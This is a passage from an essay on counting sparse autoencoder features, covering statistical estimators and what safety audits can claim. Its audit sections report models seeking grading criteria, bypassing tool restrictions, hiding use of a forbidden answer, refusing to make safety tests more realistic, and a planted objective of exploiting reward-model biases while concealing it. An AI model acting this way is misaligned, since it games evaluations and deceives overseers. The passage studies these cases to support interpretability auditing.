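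A prior directly on the number of clusters can fix this if the rest of the model is exactly right. But Diana Cai, Trevor Campbell and Tamara Broderick showed in 2021 that if the assumed shape of the clusters is even slightly wrong, the estimated number can grow without limit, because extra clusters improve the fit. These theorems are about clusters, not SAE features, but Bayesian SAEs could have the same problem, since nobody expects activation vectors to follow a simple statistical model exactly.

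Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, tested a partly Bayesian design on a small language model, adding random noise to each latent's activity before keeping the largest ones. They hoped the noise would make near-identical latents merge into more general ones, which would control the level of detail without changing the width. But the noise was much larger than the differences that determine which latents are kept. When they ran the same token twice, the two sets of active latents overlapped only slightly more than random sets would. The share of variance explained fell from 90% to 33%. The design also had a fixed width of 2,048, so it could not have inferred the number of latents even if it had worked.

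### The other number to choose

The coloured shapes need six latents or nine, depending on how many can be active at once (L0). A rule for choosing the width therefore needs a value for L0, and the wrong value can produce the wrong features.

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows this with artificial data. Its smallest example has five perpendicular features, each present on 40% of inputs, so two are active on average. One feature tends to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 learned all five features correctly. Another SAE started with the correct directions but moved away from them when trained with an L0 of 1.8. Its latents for those four features each took on part of the feature they occur with, or a negative part of it when the correlations were negative.

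A larger example had 50 features, with about 11 active at a time. At an L0 of 5, an SAE whose latents incorrectly mixed features had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while one with exactly the right directions had an error of 4.88, so choosing by reconstruction error would have selected the wrong dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low in their setting, the correct dictionary is not even a local optimum. Setting L0 too high also mixed features, but many latents stayed correct.

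To look for the right L0 when the features are unknown, they measure how much the SAE's directions overlap, using the average absolute cosine over all pairs. Latents that mix features share components, so they overlap more. On the artificial data, overlap was lowest at the true L0 of 11. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, overlap rose sharply below an L0 of about 200. These SAEs also detected known concepts best at an L0 near 200, while many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

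This is good evidence against very low values, but weaker evidence for 200 itself. For one Gemma layer, the overlap was nearly constant over a wide range of higher values. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also suspect that a single L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others. Their comparison used one width, so the best L0 could differ for a dictionary of a million latents. They add that description length can't be used to choose L0 at a fixed width, because the method compares only dictionaries with nearly equal error, and the error changes with L0.

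An SAE may fail to recover the true features even with the correct width and L0. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 features, with an average of 20 active in each vector, and set the SAEs' width and L0 to match. When some features were much rarer than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and TopK recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK, a closely related design, recovered three of the 3,200.

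### Rules and purposes

Each rule can be principled for some purpose, but each also needs decisions that the network does not supply.

| Rule | Purpose | To decide first |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a null | Exclude latents that an untrained network would also give | The null and the score |
| Reconstruction of new data | Rebuild activation vectors accurately | The budget and L0 |
| Shortest description | Compress activation vectors | The permitted error and the code |
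| Stability | Report latents that others can reproduce | The threshold, and whether to count or take shares |
| Task performance | Do the task well | The task and the measure of success |
| Bayesian inference | Update stated beliefs about the number | The prior and the statistical model |

Task performance has the clearest justification, because a bad choice of width shows up as a worse result. Description length comes closest to a general rule, since it weighs width against sparsity in the same unit. But its answer for the coloured shapes changes from nine to six when the code changes, even though the network and data stay the same. None of the six rules gives a width until the researcher chooses a purpose. A researcher can defend 32,768 latents as the best width for detecting certain concepts in a certain layer, but that doesn't make 32,768 the number of features in the layer.

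## Can the number of undiscovered features be estimated?

Ecologists have a similar problem when they count species, because some species never turn up however long they trap. Since the 1940s, statisticians have studied how to estimate the number missed, which is called the unseen species problem. Their methods need only a count of how often each observed species turned up, so a researcher might hope to apply them to features without first finding the right dictionary width.

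### Butterflies and Shakespeare

In the early 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught 118 species exactly once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. He then asked the statistician Ronald Fisher how many new species he would find in another two years. Irving Good and George Toulmin improved on Fisher's answer in 1956. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2016), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, quote the calculation, which uses the counts of species caught up to 15 times:

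$$118 - 74 + 44 - 24 + 29 - \ldots - 12 + 6 = 75$$

To see why the signs alternate, suppose Corbet's traps catch a certain species $\lambda$ times in two years on average. If catches are random, the probability of exactly $i$ catches is $e^{-\lambda}\lambda^i/i!$. The probability of missing the species on the first trip and catching it on the second is

$$e^{-\lambda}(1-e^{-\lambda}) = e^{-\lambda}\lambda - e^{-\lambda}\frac{\lambda^2}{2!} + e^{-\lambda}\frac{\lambda^3}{3!} - \ldots$$

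The terms on the right are the probabilities of catching it exactly once, twice and three times on the first trip. Summed over all species, they become the expected numbers of species caught once, twice and three times. Corbet had already counted these, so he didn't need to know $\lambda$ for any species. If $f_i$ is the number of species seen exactly $i$ times, and the new search is $t$ times as long as the old one, the Good-Toulmin estimate of new species is

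$$U(t) = t f_1 - t^2 f_2 + t^3 f_3 - \ldots$$

The formula works well for $t$ up to 1. Beyond that, the powers of $t$ magnify chance variation in the later counts. For four more years of trapping ($t = 2$), the formula predicts 8,388 new species from Corbet's full table, but −188,220 without the table's last column.

Orlitsky and colleagues fix this by giving the later terms less weight. They prove that $n$ observations are enough to predict what will turn up in a new sample up to roughly $\ln n$ times as large, and that no method can do much better for every possible population. For 100 million observations, $\ln n$ is only about 18.

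*The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes the same problem with words instead of species. In 1976, Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted asked how many words Shakespeare knew but never used. His works contain 884,647 words in total and 31,534 different ones, of which 14,376 appear once and 4,343 twice. Efron and Thisted predicted about 11,430 new words in an equal amount of newly discovered Shakespeare. They could conclude only that his whole unused vocabulary had at least 35,000 words.

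### The next word and the whole vocabulary

Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, warns against confusing how much one could discover with how much one will discover. For software, the first is the number of bugs that exist, and the second is the number users will run into in a given period.

The second question is easiest when it concerns only the next observation. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind is

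$$\hat{M} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

For Shakespeare, this is 14,376/884,647, or 1.6%. Alan Turing devised the formula while working on the Enigma code, and Good published it in 1953. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a simple justification, but Good later forgot the details. *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator* (Hsu, 2025) gives a simple justification. Suppose we remove one observation from the sample. The rest lack its kind only if that kind was seen exactly once. If we repeat this for every observation, the rest lack the removed observation's kind in a share $f_1/n$ of cases.

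The estimate is accurate even when the number of kinds is unknown. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) reviews proofs that its error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The paper also shows that the expected probability of a new kind depends almost entirely on the expected counts $f_1, f_2, \ldots$ of kinds already seen. The remaining term depends on the unknown population and shrinks exponentially as the sample grows.

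For the total number of unseen kinds, ecologists often use an estimator that Anne Chao published in 1984:

$$\hat{f}_0 = \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

The Chao estimator puts the number of unseen kinds at $f_1^2/(2f_2)$, where $f_i$ is the number of kinds seen exactly $i$ times. It gives 94 more species for Corbet's butterflies and about 23,800 more words for Shakespeare. Rajaraman, Chandra and colleagues (2020), in *Convergence of Chao Unseen Species Estimator*, show that it is a lower bound. If the count of each kind follows a Poisson distribution with its own mean $\lambda$, the expected values of $f_0$, $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the sums of $e^{-\lambda}$, $\lambda e^{-\lambda}$ and $\lambda^2e^{-\lambda}/2$ over all kinds. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives $E[f_0] \ge E[f_1]^2/(2E[f_2])$. The two sides are equal only if all kinds are equally common, so otherwise the formula gives too low a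 number.

Usually, only a lower bound on the number of undiscovered features can be estimated, because many extremely rare features can leave the same evidence as a few less rare ones. The table compares two invented sets of rare features in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rare features | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Frequency of each | once per billion tokens | once per trillion tokens |
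| Expected number seen once | 10 | 10 |
| Expected number seen twice | 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| Chance of a new one on the next token | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

In both cases, the researcher will probably see about ten features once and none twice. Chao's formula then divides by zero, but replacing $f_2$ with $f_2 + 1$ gives 50. The true number is about 20 times as large in the first case and 20,000 times as large in the second. Good-Turing gives the right answer for the next token in both cases.

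Rajaraman and colleagues say that estimating the total number of kinds is ill-posed in general, because any number of kinds could be too rare to detect. The usual remedy is to assume that every kind has a frequency of at least $1/k$, which limits the total to $k$. Nobody knows such a minimum for the features of a language model.

Another option is to assume frequencies follow a power law. If $S$ is the number of kinds seen so far, Eriksson recommends predicting $S\,((1+t)^{\alpha}-1)$ new ones, with $\alpha$ estimated as $f_1/S$. For Shakespeare, $\alpha$ is 0.46, which gives about 11,700 new words for an equal amount of new text, close to Efron and Thisted's figure, and about 59,000 for nine times as much. But under this assumption the number of kinds grows without limit as more text is added, so there is no finite total to estimate.

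### Tokens with many features

A butterfly belongs to one species, but a token can have many features at once. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2019) shows that $f_1/n$ still works in this case, but it now estimates how many new features the next observation will have on average, so it can be greater than 1. In one of the paper's examples, the observations are people and the features are genetic variants in ten stretches of DNA. The estimated number of new variants in the next person was 88 after sampling 20 Yoruba people and 27 after sampling 40.

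Suppose that in a sample of 10 million tokens, 50,000 of an SAE's latents activate on exactly one token and 20,000 on exactly two. The next token should then activate an average of 0.005 latents that were not active in the sample, or one every 200 tokens. The typical error of this estimate is only about 0.00003, according to Ayed and colleagues' variance formula.

However, this calculation can't reveal features that the dictionary lacks. It estimates how often latents that haven't yet activated will do so, and the researcher already knows how many latents there are. A feature without its own latent will never be counted, however many tokens the researcher examines.

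To estimate what a dictionary has missed, one could treat each training run as an observation and each latent it finds as a feature. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, and about 35% of each one's 32,768 latents had no match in the other eight. That is about 11,500 latents per SAE, so $f_1$, the total number of latents found in only one run, is about 103,000. Dividing by the number of runs, $f_1/n$ = 103,000/9, suggests that a tenth run should find about 11,500 latents that none of the first nine had. This estimate doesn't require all latents to be equally easy to find, but it applies only to runs with the same width, data and settings. It also counts unmatched latents, which may not be new features.

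Ayed and colleagues assume that features occur independently, which is unrealistic for text. Eriksson drops this assumption and requires only a fixed limit on the number of features in each observation, a condition that TopK SAEs meet by design. Without a limit, prediction can be impossible. In Eriksson's extreme example, all the animals live in one cave, so an expedition finds either all of them or none. Similarly, a sample of text with no Finnish in it could lack hundreds of features.

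The observations must still be independent. Eriksson suggests treating a day's catch of butterflies, rather than each butterfly, as one observation. Neighbouring tokens in a text usually share a topic, so a document is probably a better unit than a token. The sample size is then the number of documents, which is much smaller than the number of tokens.

Even with independent tokens, a large sample will miss most very rare features. For a feature that is active once in a billion tokens, the probability of being absent from a random sample of 100 million is

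$$(1-10^{-9})^{10^8} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90$$

If there were 1,000 such features, about 905 of them would be absent. A researcher would need about 3 billion tokens to have a 95% chance of seeing a particular one.

### Capture and recapture

To estimate the number of fish in a lake, biologists can catch some, mark them, release them and catch a second batch. If 30% of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about 30% of all the fish.

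The same reasoning can be applied to two dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose's two SAEs for Llama 3 8B had about 131,000 latents each and shared 30% of them. If every feature were equally easy to find and the two runs were independent, the total would be

$$\frac{131{,}000 \times 131{,}000}{0.30 \times 131{,}000} \approx 437{,}000$$

The two SAEs contain about 223,000 different latents between them, which would leave about 214,000 features undiscovered. This estimate is only an illustration, because neither assumption holds.

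Two of the Pythia SAEs share 42% of their latents, which gives an estimate of 78,000 features in total. But nine of them together contain 103,000 latents that appear in only one SAE, so the number of different latents already exceeds that estimate.

One reason is that some features are easier to find than others. In an invented case, 40,000 features are easy to find and 1.36 million are hard:

| Features | Number | Chance that a run finds each | Found by one run | Found by both runs |
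|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40,000 | 90% | 36,000 | 32,400 |
| Hard | 1,360,000 | 7% | 95,200 | 6,664 |
| All | 1,400,000 | | 131,200 | 39,064 |

The overlap is again about 30%, so the estimate is about 441,000, less than a third of the true total. The easy features make up most of the overlap, which makes the runs look more complete than they are.

In practice, SAEs also learn some latents much more reliably than others. Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequently active latents had matches in all eight other SAEs and the rarest had none, though some fairly common latents also lacked matches.

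If every run found exactly the most common features, two dictionaries of the same width would be identical, and the capture-recapture estimate of undiscovered features would be zero, however many remained. The two GPT-2 SAEs with 3,072 latents each and a 94% overlap come close to this. They give an estimate of about 3,270 features in total, although Leask and colleagues found many latents with new information in wider GPT-2 dictionaries. Runs also usually share training data, so they are not independent, which probably increases the overlap and lowers the estimate further.

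The estimate can also err in the other direction, when two runs describe the same subspace with different axes. Suppose a concept occupies four dimensions. One SAE could use eight latents, pointing both ways along four perpendicular axes. Another could use eight latents along four other axes, chosen so that every cosine between the two sets is 0.5 or −0.5. At the usual matching threshold of 0.7, none of the latents match, even though both SAEs cover the same four dimensions. If this explained all the unmatched latents in the Llama SAEs, the estimate would still be 214,000 undiscovered features, but the true number could be zero.

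We don't know which error is larger. The estimate also changes with the researcher's settings. In Lim and colleagues' experiment, 64% of latents recurred in both of two other runs when $k$ was 64, but only 3% did when $k$ was 256. If all features were equally easy to find, a latent's chance of recurring in one other run would be the square root of these shares, or 80% and 17%. The estimated total for the same network would then be 1.25 times the width when $k$ was 64 and almost six times the width when $k$ was 256.

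### Are features like species?

No one appears to have published an estimate of undiscovered SAE features based on these methods. The closest work concerns what language models write. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a smoothed Good-Toulmin estimator to predict how many items, such as theorems, a model has learned but not yet produced. Its experiments extrapolate from 100,000 observations to a new sample 100 times as large. Orlitsky and colleagues' theorem gives no useful guarantee at that scale, because its limit is about $\ln n$ times the original sample, or 12 times here. *UCS* (2026) uses a similar estimator to choose examples for a prompt.

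Software testers have used these methods more directly. In 2018, Marcel Böhme proposed treating automated testing as species discovery. Each randomly generated input is an observation, and each part of the program that it reaches is a species. The number of parts reached exactly once, divided by the number of inputs, estimates how many new parts the next input will reach. If testing has found no bugs, and any bug would count as a new species, this figure is also an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input will reveal one.

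That limit depends on how the inputs are generated. Many testing tools use earlier inputs to generate new ones, so the chance of a discovery changes during the search. Böhme and others reported in 2021 that the standard estimators substantially underestimate the chance of finding a bug in such searches.

The estimators all require kinds to be distinct. Testers can say in advance what counts as a new part of a program, and taxonomists can usually agree on whether two butterflies belong to the same species. Feature splitting makes it doubtful that SAEs meet this requirement, because each narrower latent would count as a new species even if it added no information. Continuous features, such as hue, raise the same problem.

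Peng and colleagues argue that features are distinct kinds. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in SAEs with about 4,000 latents had matches in all five wider SAEs. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, while principal components mostly shared none.

Their theory also predicts that a broad feature lost through splitting should return once the dictionary is wide enough to hold both it and the specific ones. They found cases in hierarchies of word beginnings, places and biological species. In all three, dictionaries of about 65,000 or 131,000 latents recovered the most features at every level.

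If Peng and colleagues are right, features can be counted like species, but capture-recapture wouldn't work. According to their theory, an SAE with suitable sparsity finds the most common features first, so two dictionaries of the same width would contain nearly the same ones. Their overlap would be almost no help in estimating how many features remain undiscovered.

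## What can a safety audit claim about coverage?

Some interpretability researchers have hoped to show that a language model is safe by listing all its features and checking that none is dangerous, an approach often called enumerative safety. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they wanted to be confident a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate anyone, and they thought enumerating its features would help. Behavioural tests can't give that confidence by themselves because nobody can try every possible input, whereas even millions of features would be far fewer to check.

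### The argument from a complete list

The argument assumes that a model has a definite list of features and that researchers have found all of them and labelled each one correctly.

SAEs have not produced a definite list of features, since dictionaries trained with different widths or seeds divide the same activation vectors differently. This would be a minor problem if every dictionary were complete, because an auditor could then check any one of them.

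Completeness matters more, but the evidence for it is weaker. Every SAE leaves a residual that may contain features missing from its dictionary, and a dangerous feature could be among them. The widest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, lacked features for many London boroughs.

Labels can also mislead. Because of absorption, a latent labelled "deception" could fail to activate on particular kinds of deception, as the "starts with S" latent failed to activate on "short".

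Even a complete and correctly labelled list of features would not show whether a model is safe. Templeton and colleagues found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet for deception, power-seeking, unsafe code and dangerous information, but they did not think the existence of these latents should change anyone's view of how dangerous models are. A model needs some representation of deception to follow the plot of a spy novel. Safety depends on when such a feature is active and what the model does with it, so an auditor would have to check the features on many inputs, and there are too many possible inputs to cover. Templeton and colleagues also stressed that they had not shown any of the features to be useful for safety.

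### How developers use SAE features

Developers now use SAEs for narrower purposes, which they describe in system cards, the reports they publish on a new model's abilities and risks. According to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), researchers trained an SAE on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. They chose concepts in advance, such as deception, distress and awareness of being tested, and used an automated pipeline that compared contrasting texts to find the matching latents. They then monitored those latents on a fraction of the transcripts from the later stages of training.

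One group of latents for test awareness was active, for genuine reasons, in about 1 in 1,000 transcripts from reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and receives rewards. Some of these transcripts came from faulty tasks, such as a request to prove a false theorem.

In another case, a tool returned 492 for a calculation whose correct answer was 491, and the model reported that the tool had returned 491. Latents related to deception were active, so the researchers suspected a lie. When they traced the computation, they found that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question and had used that instead of the tool's output. The deception latents were active after the model had given the answer, which suggests that it had detected the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. The latents were evidence of a real problem, but their labels led the researchers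 to suspect the wrong cause.

Anthropic monitored training on a larger scale for its next model, Claude Mythos Preview. The list of concepts in the model's *System Card* (April 2026) also includes unsafe behaviour and reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Researchers added other latents they had noticed while reading transcripts. They flagged a transcript if a latent's highest activity was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts, and people read the most worrying groups.

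This turned up several real problems. A "strategic manipulation" latent was active while the model searched the file system for the grading criteria, which it eventually found. Latents for stealthy investigation and bypassing security were active while the model used an application launcher to run commands that its own tools didn't allow. But the number of flagged transcripts doesn't measure how often the model misbehaved, because each latent's 99th-percentile threshold flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts.

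An auditor also can't learn what a latent does from its label alone. In one transcript, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials, but when researchers strongly amplified its "unsafe and risky code" latent, it often refused to continue. In some other cases, moderate amplification made bad behaviour more likely. Deleting every latent with an alarming name could therefore make a model less cautious.

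Anthropic's overall safety case relies mostly on other evidence. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview draws mainly on behavioural tests, monitoring and experience with earlier models, and mentions a "limited amount" of interpretability work as further reassurance. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that both severe and pervasive unknown misalignment is very unlikely. It supports this with experience of earlier models, training processes designed to be adversarial, the training of the models in question and the assessment of their alignment. None of these is a complete list of features. The report acknowledges that misalignment confined to certain contexts may be harder to find, and more harmful, than Anthropic expects.

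In April, Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as very low. By August it had raised the rating to "low", which it attributed to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The rating was still "low" in September, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5.

### Finding something and finding nothing

A positive finding can hold even if the dictionary is incomplete. If a transcript shows a model searching for the grading criteria, the model has done so at least once. The strength of a negative finding depends on how likely the method is to detect the problem if it exists.

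Anthropic sometimes draws conclusions from inactive latents. In one case, Mythos Preview had been told not to read certain database records that contained the answer to its task, but it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. No worrying latents were active while it wrote the search, so Anthropic concluded that the broad search was probably an accident. Once the answer appeared, latents related to cheating became active, and the model used the answer and hid that it had seen it. Anthropic's inference is fairly strong, because the dictionary evidently had latents that could detect cheating in that transcript.

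The evidence from a case involving Opus 4.6 is weaker. The model refused to help make safety tests more realistic, giving the confusing reason that this would undermine safety testing. Researchers looked into whether this was a cover story and found no active latents for concealment or false excuses beyond those already active on the user's request. But the request had already activated some deception latents, which would have made any deception by the model harder to detect.

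We can calculate how much a negative finding should reassure an auditor. Let $p$ be the probability, before the audit, that the model has a certain problem, and let $d$ be the probability that the audit would detect it. If there are no false alarms, then

$$P(\text{problem} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

For a problem with a prior probability of 10%, this gives:

| Detection rate | Probability of the problem after finding nothing |
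|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 30% | 7.2% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

An audit with a detection rate of 30% barely changes the probability, however many latents the auditor has read. The width of the dictionary and the share of variance it explains affect the probability only if they change $d$.

### A planted objective

One way to learn about detection rates is to plant a problem in a model and ask people to find it, as Samuel Marks and others did in 2025. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model was first trained on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. According to the documents, reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, for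 example, and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using methods that included SAEs, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team failed; it could only prompt the model, without access to its weights or training data.

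The game shows that an audit can uncover a hidden objective, and that access to the model's weights and data can matter. It doesn't give a general detection rate, because all four teams looked for the same objective in the same model.

Later experiments replaced the human teams with AI agents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite work by Trenton Bricken and others in which agents succeeded when they had an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the SAE's training data left out the invented documents. The SAE's coverage therefore depended on whether its makers already had those documents.

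Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same weakness in their own SAE, which they trained only on general data. It had latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model, and it did not reliably help the agents. An auditor using this SAE could find several of these biases and still miss their cause.

### Descriptions without a dictionary

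The agents did better with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activation vectors in ordinary text. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the one under study. The first receives a single activation vector in place of a word and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second tries to rebuild the vector from this description alone. Training rewards the first model for descriptions that let the second rebuild the vector accurately.

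Before this, both models train on another model's summaries of text, after which they explain 30% to 40% of the variance. Without this step, some runs produced garbled text, even though the vectors rebuilt from it became increasingly accurate. The finished NLAs explain 60% to 80% of the variance. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered this only slightly, so the NLAs probably don't rely much on a hidden code.

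Agents with an NLA could find the root cause of the planted misbehaviour without access to the training data. The NLA's training text did not contain the invented documents, although its starting weights came from the model trained on them. Access to the NLA did not significantly increase the number of individual biases the agents found.

An NLA has no dictionary width, and it can express in one phrase an idea for which an SAE has no latent. In that sense it avoids the counting problem. We could still count the distinct statements in its descriptions, but the number would depend on the length limit and on how finely we divided the statements.

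An NLA's description is also incomplete. The NLA leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained, and a short description can omit something that the vector contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the descriptions made false statements about the input at a substantial rate, which did not fall during training. General themes were more reliable than details, and statements that recurred across several tokens were also more reliable. The researchers warn that a model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour.

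What an NLA's explanations reveal also depends on the layer. Explanations from a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while those from a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned only specific biases. Because an NLA writes hundreds of tokens for every vector, it is also impractical to analyse more than about 10,000 tokens of a transcript.

### Coverage of what?

"Coverage" can refer to features, activation variance, inputs or behaviour, and a high figure for one doesn't imply a high figure for another. Suppose a layer has 10,000 independent features along perpendicular directions, all equally strong when present. The 1,000 common features each occur on 1% of tokens, and the 9,000 rare ones each occur on one token in a million. One of the rare features makes the model insert a security flaw into code. An SAE has found all the common features and none of the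 rare ones.

| Total | Share covered |
|---|---|
| Features | 10% |
| Activation variance | 99.9% |
| Tokens on which no feature is missing | 99.1% |
| Cases in which the model inserts the flaw | 0% |

The variance figure is high because a feature's contribution to variance is roughly proportional to how often it occurs. The common features contribute about 9.9 units in total and the rare ones only 0.009.

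A method can also explain less variance but capture more of the information being tested for. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 explained less variance than those for two smaller Claude models, but it did best on four of five tests of whether its descriptions contained known information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that the models differ too much for a clean comparison. Still, the unexplained variance evidently did not contain most of the information those tests covered.

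The unit of text can change a figure just as much. In its behavioural tests of Mythos Preview, Anthropic used an early form of the NLA to look for signs that the model knew it was being tested. After excluding tests that mentioned evaluation or monitoring, it found such awareness, spoken or unspoken, in 7.6% of the model's turns. In the same experiment, unspoken awareness appeared in 28.7% of conversations and in more than half of full investigations, each of which can contain several conversations. Some investigations ended with an open discussion of the test, which raised the last figure.

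Newer figures use a different scale. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of test transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. A score of 6 or more is supposed to mean that awareness of the test influenced a specific choice. The post criticises Anthropic for not estimating how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, we don't know how far good behaviour in tests will carry over to ordinary use.

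Sampling can also miss parts of a transcript. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the NLA detected awareness less often than it appeared explicitly in the model's responses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long, so they often missed the relevant passage.

### Why rare features can matter most

Some dangerous behaviour may happen only in unusual circumstances. The UK AI Security Institute tested Opus 4.6 over three working days and found no sabotage of safety research. It cautioned that a model might sabotage research extremely rarely, only when confident it would not be caught, or in response to some other trigger.

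Anthropic also reran 9,000 past requests from its own programmers with Opus 4.6 and flagged no sabotage. If future requests resemble these and the check misses nothing, we can be 95% confident that the sabotage rate is no higher than about 1 in 3,000. At that rate, a model could still commit sabotage more than 3,000 times in 10 million requests.

Current models have trouble deliberately taking an action only rarely. Anthropic instructed Mythos Preview to take a certain action 1% of the time and sampled 4,000 responses. With a suggested method for making random choices, the model took the action 18 times, or 0.45% of the time. Without any help, it never took the action. But a model could also act rarely by responding to a rare trigger, which doesn't require random choices.

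SAEs and random samples of text are also most likely to miss rare features. A wider dictionary should include more specific safety features, but absorption may make its latent for a broad concept such as "threat" less reliable, so it could be worse at detecting threats in general. Safe-SAIL, a 2025 framework for interpreting safety-related latents, treats choosing the SAE as a separate problem because some SAEs are better than others at producing latents for specific safety concepts.

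### Audits without a full list

Many auditors would say that they don't need a complete list of a model's features. An airport scanner can detect knives without a catalogue of everything passengers carry. Likewise, an auditor can name a concern, build a detector for it and measure how well the detector works.

A common detector is a probe, a simple classifier for detecting one property in activation vectors. Anthropic built one for test awareness by taking the average vector for prompts that described a situation as a test and subtracting the average for similar prompts that didn't. On Mythos Preview, this probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the text descriptions. Nobody could say which was right, because there is no independent record of what the model believed.

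Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their measure indirectly. For instance, they made prompts more realistic and checked that the awareness measured with the NLA fell, or at least didn't rise. Their results suggest that the measure tracks awareness, but they warn that it doesn't give the true rate.

Planted cases solve this problem because the researchers know the right answer. If auditors find all of 20 varied planted problems, we can be 95% confident that their detection rate for problems of that kind is at least 86%. If they find three out of three, that lower bound falls to 37%. Researchers also need to include some models with nothing planted to measure false alarms.

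This is a better basis for a safety claim than a count of latents, but it covers only concerns someone has thought of. Planted problems may also be easier to find than real ones, especially if the real ones developed gradually during training.

Open-ended searches can help find problems that auditors didn't anticipate. Anthropic looks for the latents whose activity changes most during training, without choosing concepts in advance. This search found a large increase in test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and nothing particularly worrying in Opus 4.6.

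NLAs helped in a similar way when an early version of Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to a message in English. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker well before any obvious clue. This led researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. Few people would have thought to build a probe for that. But an open-ended search doesn't show how many other surprises remain.

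### What a coverage statement would specify

A defensible statement would say what its percentages are percentages of, and give enough detail for others to repeat the analysis. When Anthropic describes its SAEs for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, it gives the approximate depth of the layer and the stage of training, but not the width, the number of seeds or the size of the residual. Those details matter less for investigating a single transcript than for claiming that something is absent. Such a claim could look like this invented example:

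> We trained three SAEs with different seeds on layer 20 of 30, using 2 billion tokens of coding transcripts. Each had 65,536 latents and left 15% of the variance of new activation vectors unexplained. In the first SAE, 60% of the latents had a match in both of the others, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. We also trained 40 copies of the model to weaken security code, each in response to a different trigger. Auditors who did not know the triggers found the problem in 34 copies (85%, with a 95% confidence interval of 70% to 94%). They raised no false alarms on 40 unaltered copies of an older model. Using the same methods, they found no such problem in the model we plan to release.

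If the probability of such a problem was 1% before the audit, it is now about 0.15%, or 0.3% if the true detection rate is only 70%. This assumes that a real trigger would be as easy to find as the planted ones. The example doesn't include the share of the model's features that the SAEs found, because nobody knows the total.
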